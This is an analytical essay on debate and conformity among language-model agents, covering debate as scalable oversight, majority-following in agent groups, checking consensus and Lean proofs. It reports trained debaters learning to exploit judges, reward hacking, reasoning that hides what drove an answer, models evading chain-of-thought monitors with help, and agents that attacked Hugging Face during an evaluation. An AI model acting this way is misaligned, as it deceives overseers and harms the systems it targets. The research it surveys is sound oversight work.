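Resistance to persuasion varies widely between models, and training can change it. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tried to talk six models out of their answers on general facts, medicine and social bias over several turns. They then trained some models to resist. GPT-4o-mini reached 98.6 per cent robustness, and Mistral 7B rose from 35.7 to 79.3 per cent. Llama models stayed below 14 per cent even after training on their own failures. High robustness does not by itself show that a model weighs arguments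 well, because a model that ignored every message would also be robust.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain and checked the models' factual claims. The training methods and prompts that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. These methods and prompts worked largely by getting the models to offer more information, so a message with many factual claims can be both more convincing and less reliable. However, the study measured changes in people's political attitudes, and an AI agent answering a factual question may respond differently.

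### Do receivers check the steps?

The design of an experiment can make it hard for the receiver to check what it is told. Ko and colleagues told the representative not to explain its answer, so most of their models could not rework the problem in writing. They also tested o4-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, against adversaries built on GPT-4o. On stories about gender that contained the answer, five adversaries reduced o4-mini's accuracy from 94.3 to 58.2 per cent and GPT-4o's from 93.5 to 38.8 per cent. Reasoning first seems to help, though the two models differ in other ways and o4-mini still got many of these questions wrong.

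In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), asking twelve models to reason step by step in writing before answering lowered their conformity to a unanimous wrong majority from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent on the same questions. Larger models conformed less than smaller ones when they reasoned first, but without reasoning, size didn't reliably predict conformity. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise cites earlier work in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade.

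The premise that receivers don't check the reasoning they are sent is therefore too strong as a general claim. It holds best for small models and for prompts that rush the model. Written reasoning doesn't prove that a model checked, however, because Batra and colleagues found that small models had often settled on a peer's answer before writing anything.

### An opponent with a reason to attack

The main objection to the argument is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute if someone gains from attacking it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei relied on this asymmetry in 2018 when they proposed debate before a human judge. A debater who claims that 10,403 is prime must defend the claim against every possible divisor, but the opponent only has to name one, such as 101. The judge can check that division without testing the other candidates. A debater who sees a flaw in the other's case has a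 reason to point it out, because one wins when the other loses.

"AI safety via debate" tested debate with images instead of language. Two programs debated which handwritten digit was in a picture, revealing one pixel at a time to a simple image classifier that acted as judge. With six pixels in total, the judge identified 88.9 per cent of digits when the debaters chose the pixels, compared with 59.4 per cent when the pixels were random.

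Akbir Khan and colleagues extended this to language in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two copies of a strong model argued for different answers to a question about a story that the judge couldn't read. Weaker models acting as judges were right 76 per cent of the time and human judges 88 per cent, compared with 48 and 60 per cent without any help. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, the opposite of what the argument from persuasion implies.

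The debaters in that experiment could make verifiable disclosures, because they could quote the story and the system marked the quotations that really appeared in it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the passage, so part of that advantage comes from finding evidence rather than from judging arguments better.

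In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues added tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate still beat consultancy, which uses a single adviser, when the researchers assigned the adviser a right or wrong answer at random. But on tasks without hidden information, debate didn't reliably beat a judge that answered without help.

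In a consultancy, where the judge hears one adviser and no opponent, the adviser's persuasive skill can make the judge less accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in consultancies with human participants, many of the judge's errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

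### Newer debaters and weaker judges

Two later experiments with human judges favour debate over consultancy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after a debate but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after consultancy, in which they heard a single adviser.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments* used a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, on scientific and technological developments that few people know about. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent with debate and went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent with consultancy. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and its final accuracy wasn't far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Weaker models benefited less consistently as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent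 but lowered Gemma-3-4B's from 72.3 to 47.5.

Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such differences. In their protocol, a strong model proposes a solution, a second copy of that model (the critic) agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. They compared this with a version that had no critic. The tasks were programming problems and visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, and the judge could see the whole problem. The score is the average of the judge's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

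| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The critic helped in three pairings, mostly because the judge approved fewer wrong solutions. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge also checked much less once a critic had joined, and treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. Adding a critic can therefore make a judge less likely to do its own checking. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues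 acknowledge.

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference in these experiments. A single independent critique gave the judge most of the benefit. This fits the economists' distinction, because a useful critique discloses something the judge can test without a reply, such as an input on which the program fails.

The debaters in these experiments were following instructions, whereas Irving, Christiano and Amodei's argument is about debaters that training has rewarded for winning. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* cites two studies from 2026 that did train debaters. Wells and colleagues found that training improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught debaters to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task as intended) than standard training with feedback from an AI judge.

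### What agents that seek agreement lack

Agents debating to reach a shared answer are free to concede, so none of them gains anything by pressing an objection. In a debate before a judge, each debater must keep defending its side, so the judge hears arguments both for and against an answer.

If the agents start out in agreement, perhaps none of them will make the opposing case. Zhu and colleagues found that about a fifth of ordinary debates among Qwen agents began with no right answers. In those debates, the agents argue only over wrong answers unless one of them changes its mind unprompted. A protocol that assigns one debater to each possible answer would include the right answer even if no agent believed it.

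The agents are also both advocates and judges, and no one outside the exchange decides whether a change of answer was justified. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* suggests that this matters even after a proper debate. People were about as accurate after discussing a debate with one another (62.2 per cent) as before (63.0 per cent). When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. Most of that loss came from panels whose majority had started with the true background belief.

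Having an opponent may matter less than having an outside judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a cooperative protocol in which two strong models try to resolve their disagreement before a weaker judge decides. Judges were more accurate with the cooperative protocol in 10 of 12 conditions. The judges were GPT-4o-mini, an older model, and Gemma-3-4B, a small one, so stronger judges might gain more from debate.

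### A flaw that neither side can find

In 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes described the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater breaks a false claim into many parts and neither side can tell which part is false. The claim is then hard to refute because the opponent can't find the flaw.

Suppose the dishonest debater claims that 10,403 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a divisor between 2 and 101. The debater splits the claim into ten smaller ones: the number has no divisor from 2 to 11, none from 12 to 21, and so on, ending with none from 92 to 101. The opponent may challenge one of these claims, and the judge examines only that one. Only the last claim is false.

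With such a small number, the opponent will quickly find the divisor 101. But some numbers are hundreds of digits long and nobody can factor them in a reasonable time, although a quick test shows they aren't prime. The opponent then knows that one of the ten ranges contains a divisor, but not which one. If it guesses, nine times out of ten it challenges a true claim and the judge decides for the liar. The judge can't reject every argument of this kind, because a debater defending a real prime could make the same argument.

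Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that obfuscated arguments arose naturally in early experiments. An agent can also produce one sincerely, by writing a long derivation with a mistake that neither it nor its peers can locate, even if a peer has good reason to think the conclusion is wrong.

### Estimating the steps instead of refuting one

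Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply by changing what the opponent has to do. One debater, the prover, still divides the claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives each part a probability instead of naming the false one. The prover must then pick one probability and claim that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part until a person can judge the remaining question.

In the example, the estimator could give each of the ten ranges a 90 per cent chance of containing no divisor, which is consistent with knowing that exactly one range contains a divisor. If the prover doesn't know where the divisor is either, it can't reliably pick a figure that is wrong in a known direction. The task of finding the flaw therefore shifts from the honest side to the dishonest side.

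Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that an honest prover can win against any estimator, and that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computation. The results apply to yes-or-no questions for which a checkable proof exists whichever answer is right, and they rely on human judgement as the standard for the small questions at the end. The estimator's guarantee also requires that the estimator can adapt to the prover's chosen strategy.

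The most restrictive assumption is stability, which requires the honest prover to have at least one argument whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. If an argument has 100 independent steps that must all hold, and each is 99 per cent likely to be right, the whole argument holds only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it holds 90 per cent of the time. Nobody can reliably tell these cases apart by reading the steps, so the estimator can defeat the argument by assigning slightly lower probabilities. A case for a program is more stable if it rests on many overlapping tests, because it survives doubts about any one test.

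If every available argument is unstable, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because it makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. The current version of their main theorem corrects an error in an earlier version's definition of stability. The proof concerns a game with a judge and rewards, so its guarantee does not extend to agents that simply exchange explanations until they agree.

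### Where the argument holds

For a short calculation, a puzzle or a piece of code, a message can contain all the evidence the receiver needs. A false argument may still sound convincing, but multiplying the numbers or running the program will reveal the error. A receiver who doesn't check can still be misled. The stronger judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiments checked often enough to benefit.

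Questions of fact are different because the evidence is usually outside the conversation. When agent A wrote that Brazil's government moved to Brasília in 1960, agent C could only compare this with what it already knew or trust A. Access to documents would let C check the date. But a sender can still mislead with accurate quotations by leaving out those that contradict its claim. Finding the omitted evidence requires an opposing agent or a receiver that does its own search.

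A receiver may be able to check any single step of a long argument but not all of them, so even a careful receiver has to trust the rest. This is less of a problem for stable arguments, in which an error in one step is less likely to overturn the conclusion.

All three premises hold best for forecasts, policy and questions of value. Agents can disclose facts that bear on such questions, but how much weight each fact deserves is a matter of judgement. A receiver can't verify that weighting, and a capable model can argue persuasively for any of several incompatible ones.

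## Does conformity grow in large populations of agents?

Most of the agents in the experiments so far had ten peers or fewer. A majority of hundreds might be harder to resist than a majority of six, but each member also accounts for less of what an agent reads. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tested groups of up to 1,000 agents in *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (2026). The work first appeared in 2024 as *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, and its ten Claude, GPT and Llama models date from 2023 and 2024.

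### A choice between k and z

The agents chose between two equally good options, named k and z. Each group began evenly divided. At every step, a program picked one agent at random, showed it the current choices of all the others and asked which option it wanted to support. The agent had no memory of earlier steps and couldn't see its own last choice. The prompt contained no instruction to agree.

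In groups of 50, agents built on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity in all 20 runs. Agents built on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did within the limit of about ten turns per agent.

De Marzo and colleagues found that one formula describes nearly all the models. Let $m$ be the gap between the two sides as a share of the group, so that 30 agents against 20 gives $m = 0.2$. An agent then picks the first option with probability

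$$P(m) = \frac{1}{2}\bigl[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\bigr]$$

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Only $\beta$, which the researchers call the majority force, differs between models. If it is zero, agents choose as if by coin toss, and if it is high, they nearly always join the larger side. GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't fit the formula, because it sometimes went against a small majority.

The critical value of the majority force is 1. An agent facing a 60 per cent majority joins it 55 per cent of the time if the force is 0.5, about 60 per cent if it is 1, and 69 per cent if it is 2. When the force is below 1, agents join a majority less often than its share of the population, so the majority shrinks back towards an even split. When the force is above 1, they join it more often than its share, so a small lead that arises by chance grows.

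Physicists use the same formula in the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet. Each atom is a tiny magnet that points up or down and tends to line up with the rest, while heat disturbs this alignment. The majority force corresponds to the inverse of temperature, so a group with a weak majority force has no lasting majority, just as a hot magnet loses its magnetism. The gap $m$ at which a group settles solves $m = \tanh(\beta m)$, where $\beta$ is the majority force. For a majority force of 2, the group settles with about 98 per cent of its agents on one option, and which option that is depends on chance.

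### Limits on unanimity

With a majority force of 2, a group of 50 has about one dissenter at any moment, so it will often be unanimous by chance, whereas a group of 1,000 has about 21 and will practically never be unanimous. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that a group reaches unanimity quickly if its majority force exceeds half the natural logarithm of its size. This threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Below it, the expected wait for unanimity grows exponentially with group size.

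For most models, the majority force also weakened as groups grew. The researchers estimated the largest group that could still reach unanimity by finding the size at which this force fell to the threshold.

| Model | Estimated limit |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 agents |
| GPT-4o | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000, the largest size tested |

More capable models had higher limits, but all the models tested are now old, and newer ones may have quite different limits. The measured time to unanimity for 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents comes from a single run.

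A group larger than its limit can still agree almost completely. With a majority force of 2, 98 per cent of 1,000 agents would choose the same option, which a system requiring a two-thirds majority would count as a consensus.

The formula also gives each peer little weight. If peers were independent and each right 70 per cent of the time, a split of 30 to 20 would favour the larger side by almost 5,000 to 1. An agent with a majority force of 2 chooses that side with odds of only about 2.2 to 1, as if each peer were right 52 per cent of the time. In a group of 500 with the same majority force, a split of 300 to 200 gives the same odds, so each peer counts for a tenth as much. The agents respond to the percentage of peers on each side rather than the number. That isn't a mistake here, because there is no right answer for the peers' choices to be evidence of.

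### Groups that settle against their own preference

The options had meaning in a follow-up by De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They gave groups of 50 agents 100 pairs of opinions, mostly political, and tested nine models. A second number, the bias $h$, now describes how far a model leans towards one option:

$$P(m) = \frac{1}{2}\bigl[\tanh(\beta(m + h)) + 1\bigr]$$

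With a majority force of 2 and a bias of 0.2, an agent whose peers are evenly divided picks its favoured option 69 per cent of the time. A group that starts evenly divided ends with 99 per cent of its agents on that option. But if more than about 72 per cent start on the other option, 94 per cent end on it, which De Marzo and colleagues call collective misalignment.

The term overstates the finding, which is only that a group settles on a different option from the one it would have reached from an even start. The option it settles on need not be one that people would consider bad. Some of the pairs of options were harmless, such as pizza and pasta.

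Whether a group can get stuck in this way depends on both numbers. The table uses the researchers' formula to show the strongest preference a majority can override, measured by how often an agent picks its favoured option when its peers are evenly divided.

| Majority force | Strongest preference a majority can override |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 60% |
| 2 | 74% |
| 3 | 93% |
| 4 | 99% |

In groups of agents using Google's Gemma 3 27B, the starting split affected the final opinion on one topic but not on another. When the choice was between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", evenly split groups moved to self-identification, but when 90 per cent of the agents started on biological sex classification, almost every run ended there. When the choice was between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the groups ended on renewable energy whatever the starting split.

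The formula predicts that groups could get stuck on more than 60 per cent of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent with a Gemini 2.5 model and about 30 per cent with GPT-5 mini. The researchers tested this on 20 pairs per model by starting groups with 95 per cent of agents on the less favoured option, and the prediction distinguished the groups that stayed there from those that returned to the favoured option. Changing the prompt's introduction altered both numbers somewhat, so a group may get stuck on a pair under one wording but not another.

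This study tested three models in groups of 20 to 500 agents. As the groups grew, the majority force stayed the same or rose slightly, while the bias tended to fall, so larger groups may get stuck a little more easily. The two studies' results on group size could differ because they used different models or different kinds of options.

Larger models in the same family also tended to follow the majority more, though the difference was large in only one of three families. Weng and colleagues had found that larger models were usually more independent on reasoning questions. Perhaps a more capable model pays closer attention to its peers' choices but is also more likely to know when they are wrong, which helps it resist them only when there is a right answer.

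### Why the state persists

De Marzo and colleagues then added stubborn agents, which always support the same option, and later removed them. In the gender example, 35 stubborn agents moved 50 ordinary ones to the less favoured option, and the ordinary agents stayed there after the removal. In a similar test with renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

Each agent, with no memory of the stubborn ones, keeps choosing the new option because it sees that nearly all the others have chosen it. Physicists call this dependence on past conditions hysteresis. Iron, for example, stays magnetised after the magnet is gone.

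Moving the group back can be much easier than moving it away from its favoured option. With a majority force of 2 and a bias of 0.2, the formula implies that about 20 stubborn agents would be needed to move 50 ordinary ones off that option, while three on the other side would be enough to bring them back. In a real group, chance would make these figures less exact. For some pairs that the researchers tested, stubborn agents numbering less than 10 per cent of the ordinary ones were enough to tip the group.

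Testing agents individually would miss their conformity, because each agent still picks its favoured option unless it is shown a majority. Adding a list of peers' choices to the test would reveal the conformity. De Marzo and colleagues note that such a list could be invented, so a single agent can be misled in the same way without any real group.

### Conventions that spread in pairs

Agents can also converge without seeing the whole group. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired agents at random from a population of 24. Both agents in a pair chose a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if their letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw the results of its last five encounters, but nobody told it that it belonged to a population.

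All four models settled on a single letter, three of them within about 15 rounds. Populations of 200 agents also settled on a single letter. The incentive matters because the agents were instructed to score points, so an agent that copied its last partner was following its instructions.

Some letters won more often than others, even when single agents showed no initial preference between them. Agents built on Llama 3.1 70B, given only Q and M, chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in their first encounter, which is consistent with no preference. By the third encounter, they chose M 56.3 per cent of the time. The difference came from how they reacted to their history. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8 per cent of the time. An agent that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q next only 45.1 per cent of the time. The bias was therefore already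 present in single agents, but a test with an empty history couldn't detect it.

Once a population had settled on a letter, Ashery and colleagues added a committed minority that always used the other one. The share needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2 per cent to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter the population had adopted. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent. Llama 3.1 70B populations abandoned the weaker letter without a committed minority.

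Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may be reproducing what they learned in training, since the naming game is a well-known experiment. This objection weakens the claim that the agents developed conventions spontaneously. It matters less to anyone running many agents together, because the agents converge whether or not the game was in their training data.

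### Larger groups, more predictable answers

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of population size directly in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate populations of up to thousands of agents.

Separate groups of agents were more likely to settle on the same word when the groups were larger. Single GPT-4o agents had no clear preference between "White" and "African", but 59.9 per cent of groups of three settled on "African", as did 72.0 per cent of groups of ten, 98.1 per cent of groups of 100 and practically all groups of 1,000. Early luck often decides the result in small groups, but it averages out in large ones, so a slight tendency in how agents react to their history nearly always decides the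 result there.

The same averaging makes large majorities reliable in Condorcet's theorem, where it amplifies the voters' accuracy, but here it amplifies a tendency that all copies of a model share. A second group of 1,000 copies giving the same answer would therefore add little evidence that the answer is right. Different models can settle on different words. Given a choice between "her" and "his", populations of Qwen and Microsoft's Phi settled on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", though single agents of all four had nearly the same preferences.

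### From choices to reasons

Unlike agents in a debate, the agents in these studies exchanged choices without arguments. Flint and colleagues also tried a version in which agents added a short justification for their word, and the effect of group size remained. But the words were arbitrary, so no justification could be right or wrong, and the agents still had no good argument to recognise.

Several features of De Marzo and colleagues' experiments probably made agents conform more than they would in a debate. The agents couldn't see their own earlier answers, and Ni and Zou found that hiding these made some models give in much more often. The agents also replied with only the name of an option, and in the follow-up the researchers turned the models' reasoning off or kept it to a minimum. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, having models reason in writing before they answered roughly halved conformity.

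On a factual question, agents' knowledge could have the same effect as the bias. If so, a group that knows the answer well would recover from a wrong majority, while an unsure group could stay wrong. This fits Bellina and colleagues' finding that agents conform more when a task is hard, but none of these studies tested it on questions with a right answer. Arguments could help an unsure group if agents check them, or make a wrong majority harder to overturn if they don't.

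Peers also seem to influence agents outside such games. When OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, some cited what other agents were doing as a reason to continue.

To keep costs down, designers of a debate among 1,000 agents may give each agent a tally of choices instead of everyone's reasoning, since the total amount of reading grows roughly with the square of the group's size. This may also make large debates more like these experiments.

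## How can a consensus be checked?

An operator can start checking whether a group's shared answer is right by reading what the agents have already written. This takes little effort, but the same text may have misled the agents. Stronger checks require a new attempt at the question or evidence from outside language, such as whether a program works when it is run.

### Comparing the agents' reasons

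Agents that give the same answer may have incompatible reasons for it. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) describes three agents that correctly recommend the drug atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat, though at most one of their explanations can be right. One writes that atropine stimulates a receptor, another that it blocks a different receptor, and the third that it inhibits an enzyme.

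Wang and Yang wrote a program that splits each agent's reasoning into steps and matches every step with the closest one in a peer's reasoning. It then measures how often matched steps contradict each other and how similar they are in meaning. They applied it to three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B that answered questions from two medical tests and debated for one round. The table covers only agents that shared the majority's answer.

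| | MedQA | MedThink-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory steps before the debate | 10.4% | 14.4% |
| Contradictory steps after it | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| Similarity before the debate (1 = identical) | 0.801 | 0.801 |
| Similarity after it | 0.787 | 0.769 |

The agents contradicted one another less after the debate, but their reasoning became less alike. Wang and Yang call this combination the consistency illusion. On MedThink-Bench, the agents' reasoning also covered a smaller share of the points experts had listed, 8.6 percentage points lower than for agents that never communicated.

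On MedQA, a score combining the two measures hardly changed. The fall in contradictions is uncertain on both tests. After the debate, 14 to 15 per cent of the questions had no majority answer, so they were excluded from the comparison. These questions were probably harder than the rest.

Low similarity isn't always a bad sign. Wang and Yang examined the 50 MedQA cases with the lowest combined scores among those that the group answered correctly. In 23 of them, the agents had reasoned differently without contradicting each other. Two sound arguments support an answer better than one argument written twice, at least if the agents found them separately. In 11 other cases, an agent had adopted the majority's answer without giving any reasoning, which is more concerning.

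*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) treats matching reasons as a sign of knowledge. When eight sampled answers to a medical question are all the same, its test scores how far their concluding claims imply one another. The test assumes that samples with real knowledge will cite the same mechanism, while samples that share an error will each invent their own justification. But a common misconception often has a standard justification. Eight agents that believe Brasília has always been Brazil's capital, for example, would give matching reasons and pass the test.

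Making agents' reasons more alike doesn't necessarily make their answers better either. Wang and Yang also tried a protocol in which agents had to name a medical fact behind each claim and say whether they agreed with particular claims by their peers. On MedQA, the similarity of the agents' reasons rose from 0.835 to 0.912 during the debate. The majority vote was 2.4 points less accurate than with ordinary debate, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

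### Reading the written reasoning

A person or another model can also read the agents' reasoning and look for false statements and missing steps. The reader will miss an error if they find it as plausible as the agents did. Reading the reasoning is less useful for finding out why an agent gave its answer, because the reasoning may be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't report what produced the answer.

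Miles Turpin and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They showed models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A, then asked a new question. The models favoured A, and their accuracy on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell by as much as 36 points. The models' explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and instead argued for A on other grounds.

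In the same year, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then had the model answer from the altered text. If the answer stayed the same, the model probably didn't need the reasoning. The answer changed much more often on some tasks than on others, and on most tasks larger models depended less on their written reasoning.

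Newer models, which reason at length before they answer, still leave some influences on their answers out of their written reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. A peer's answer in a debate is much like such a hint, so an agent could copy it and still write what looks like an independent derivation.

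A model's written reasoning is more informative when the model can't solve the problem without it. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied such problems in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). Models could hide what they were doing from a monitor that read their reasoning, but only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people. A long calculation is therefore more likely to show how an agent got its answer than a few sentences defending a fact it could have recalled.

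Debates include many cases of the less informative kind. Batra and colleagues found in 2026 that small models had often settled on a peer's answer before writing any reasoning. They also cite work from the same year on justifications that conceal sycophancy. The text can leave out an agent's doubts as well as what influenced it. Ni and Zou conclude that a debate's stated consensus may overstate how far its agents agree internally.

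An unfaithful argument, one that doesn't reflect how the agent reached its answer, can still be correct, and a reader can still check it. Faithfulness matters when the operator wants to count how many agents reached the answer separately, because three agents that took it from the same source may each write reasoning that looks independent.

### A fresh attempt at the question

An operator can check a consensus without relying on the agents' reasoning by giving the original question and documents to a new agent that hasn't seen the discussion. The system then compares the new agent's answer with the group's. Hiding the group's answer from the new agent is important, since agents often adopt an answer simply because a peer has given it.

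The value of this check depends on how often the new agent makes the same mistake as the group. Suppose a consensus is right 80 per cent of the time, and a checker passes 95 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones. The chance that a passed answer is right is then

$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.95}{0.80 \times 0.95 + 0.20 \times 0.20} = \frac{0.76}{0.80} = 95\%$$

If the checker shares the group's errors and passes 80 per cent of wrong answers, the figure is only about 83 per cent. The table shows what each checker does with 100 answers.

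| | Passes 20% of wrong answers | Passes 80% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers passed | 76 | 76 |
| Wrong answers passed | 4 | 16 |
| Right answers rejected | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 16 | 4 |
| Share of passed answers that are right | 95% | 83% |
| Share of rejected answers that are right | 20% | 50% |

The two checkers treat right answers identically, so an operator needs wrong answers to tell them apart. Wrong answers that the group agreed on are preferable, because a checker may easily reject random slips and still pass a mistake that several agents found convincing.

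A second checker that passes 95 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones would raise the figure from 95 to 98.9 per cent if its errors are independent of the first checker's. If it always reaches the same verdict as the first, it adds nothing, just as correlated agents count as fewer effective voters.

Using a model from another company to check a consensus is of limited help, because that model may make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models had more highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

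A fresh attempt tests the group's conclusion but not its reasons, because the new agent may reach the same answer for different reasons. It also can't reveal a fault in the question or the documents, since the new agent receives the same ones.

### Running code and opening sources

The result of a check outside language, such as running a program, doesn't depend on whether a model finds an argument convincing. But if agents agree that a program works, running it tests that claim only for the inputs used. Suppose the agents agree that every year divisible by four is a leap year, and write a program on that basis. The program gives the right result for 2000, 2023 and 2024, but wrongly counts 1900 as a leap year. If an agent that shares the mistake writes the tests, it may even include 1900 and list the wrong answer as the expected one.

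Opening a cited source exposes an invented quotation or a claim that the source doesn't support, but it doesn't show that the source is right or reveal contrary evidence that the agents left out. As a remedy, *Unanimously Wrong* proposes searching specifically for evidence against a unanimous answer and checking whether the agreement still holds.

### Formal proof

Mathematics allows a much stricter check. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, someone writes a theorem and its proof as code. A small program, the kernel, then checks that every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier results. The check is the same whether the proof came from a famous mathematician, an unreliable agent or a group of agents that had persuaded one another that it was correct. A reader must still check that the code adds no extra axioms and doesn't use the command "sorry", which stands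 in for a missing proof.

The kernel can't determine whether the formal statement means what people think it means. For example, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so Lean accepts a proof that 3 − 5 = 0. The proof is valid, but a reader thinking of ordinary subtraction would take it to establish something false. Agents that misunderstand a question in the same way could write the wrong statement in Lean and then prove it without error.

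OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 shows the value and limits of formal proof. The company published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to the Argentine news site Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that results without one might contain errors.

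A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. A sign error had invalidated the main argument of one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 other manuscripts. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the errors, while Infobae credits outside experts.

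Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told *Scientific American* that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. The company had tried about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Seeing the failures would help readers judge how reliable the model is before anyone checks a particular proof. That reliability corresponds to the 80 per cent in the checker calculation.

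### When Lean checks a different proof

A valid Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying manuscript is sound. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a simple theorem: the expression $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \geq -1$. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factors the expression as

$$(x-1)(x+1)^2$$

At $x = 0$ this gives −1, but the original expression gives 1. The correct factors are $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When asked to write the wrong argument in Lean, the model returned a correct proof with the correct factors. Lean accepted that proof, but a reader would have been wrong to take this as approval of the original argument.

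The same thing can happen whenever an AI system revises its code until Lean accepts a proof. Lean checks whether the code proves the theorem, but nothing requires the code to follow the manuscript. If the manuscript's argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it. Lean would have rejected a proof containing the sign error in OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts, but an AI system translating them into Lean might have corrected the sign without anyone noticing the mistake in the text.

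Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches between the written and Lean versions of a much more important proof. OpenAI published both versions in September 2026, when it announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the written proof requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result requires five and is therefore weaker. For another estimate, the Lean version uses a different bound and a different argument.

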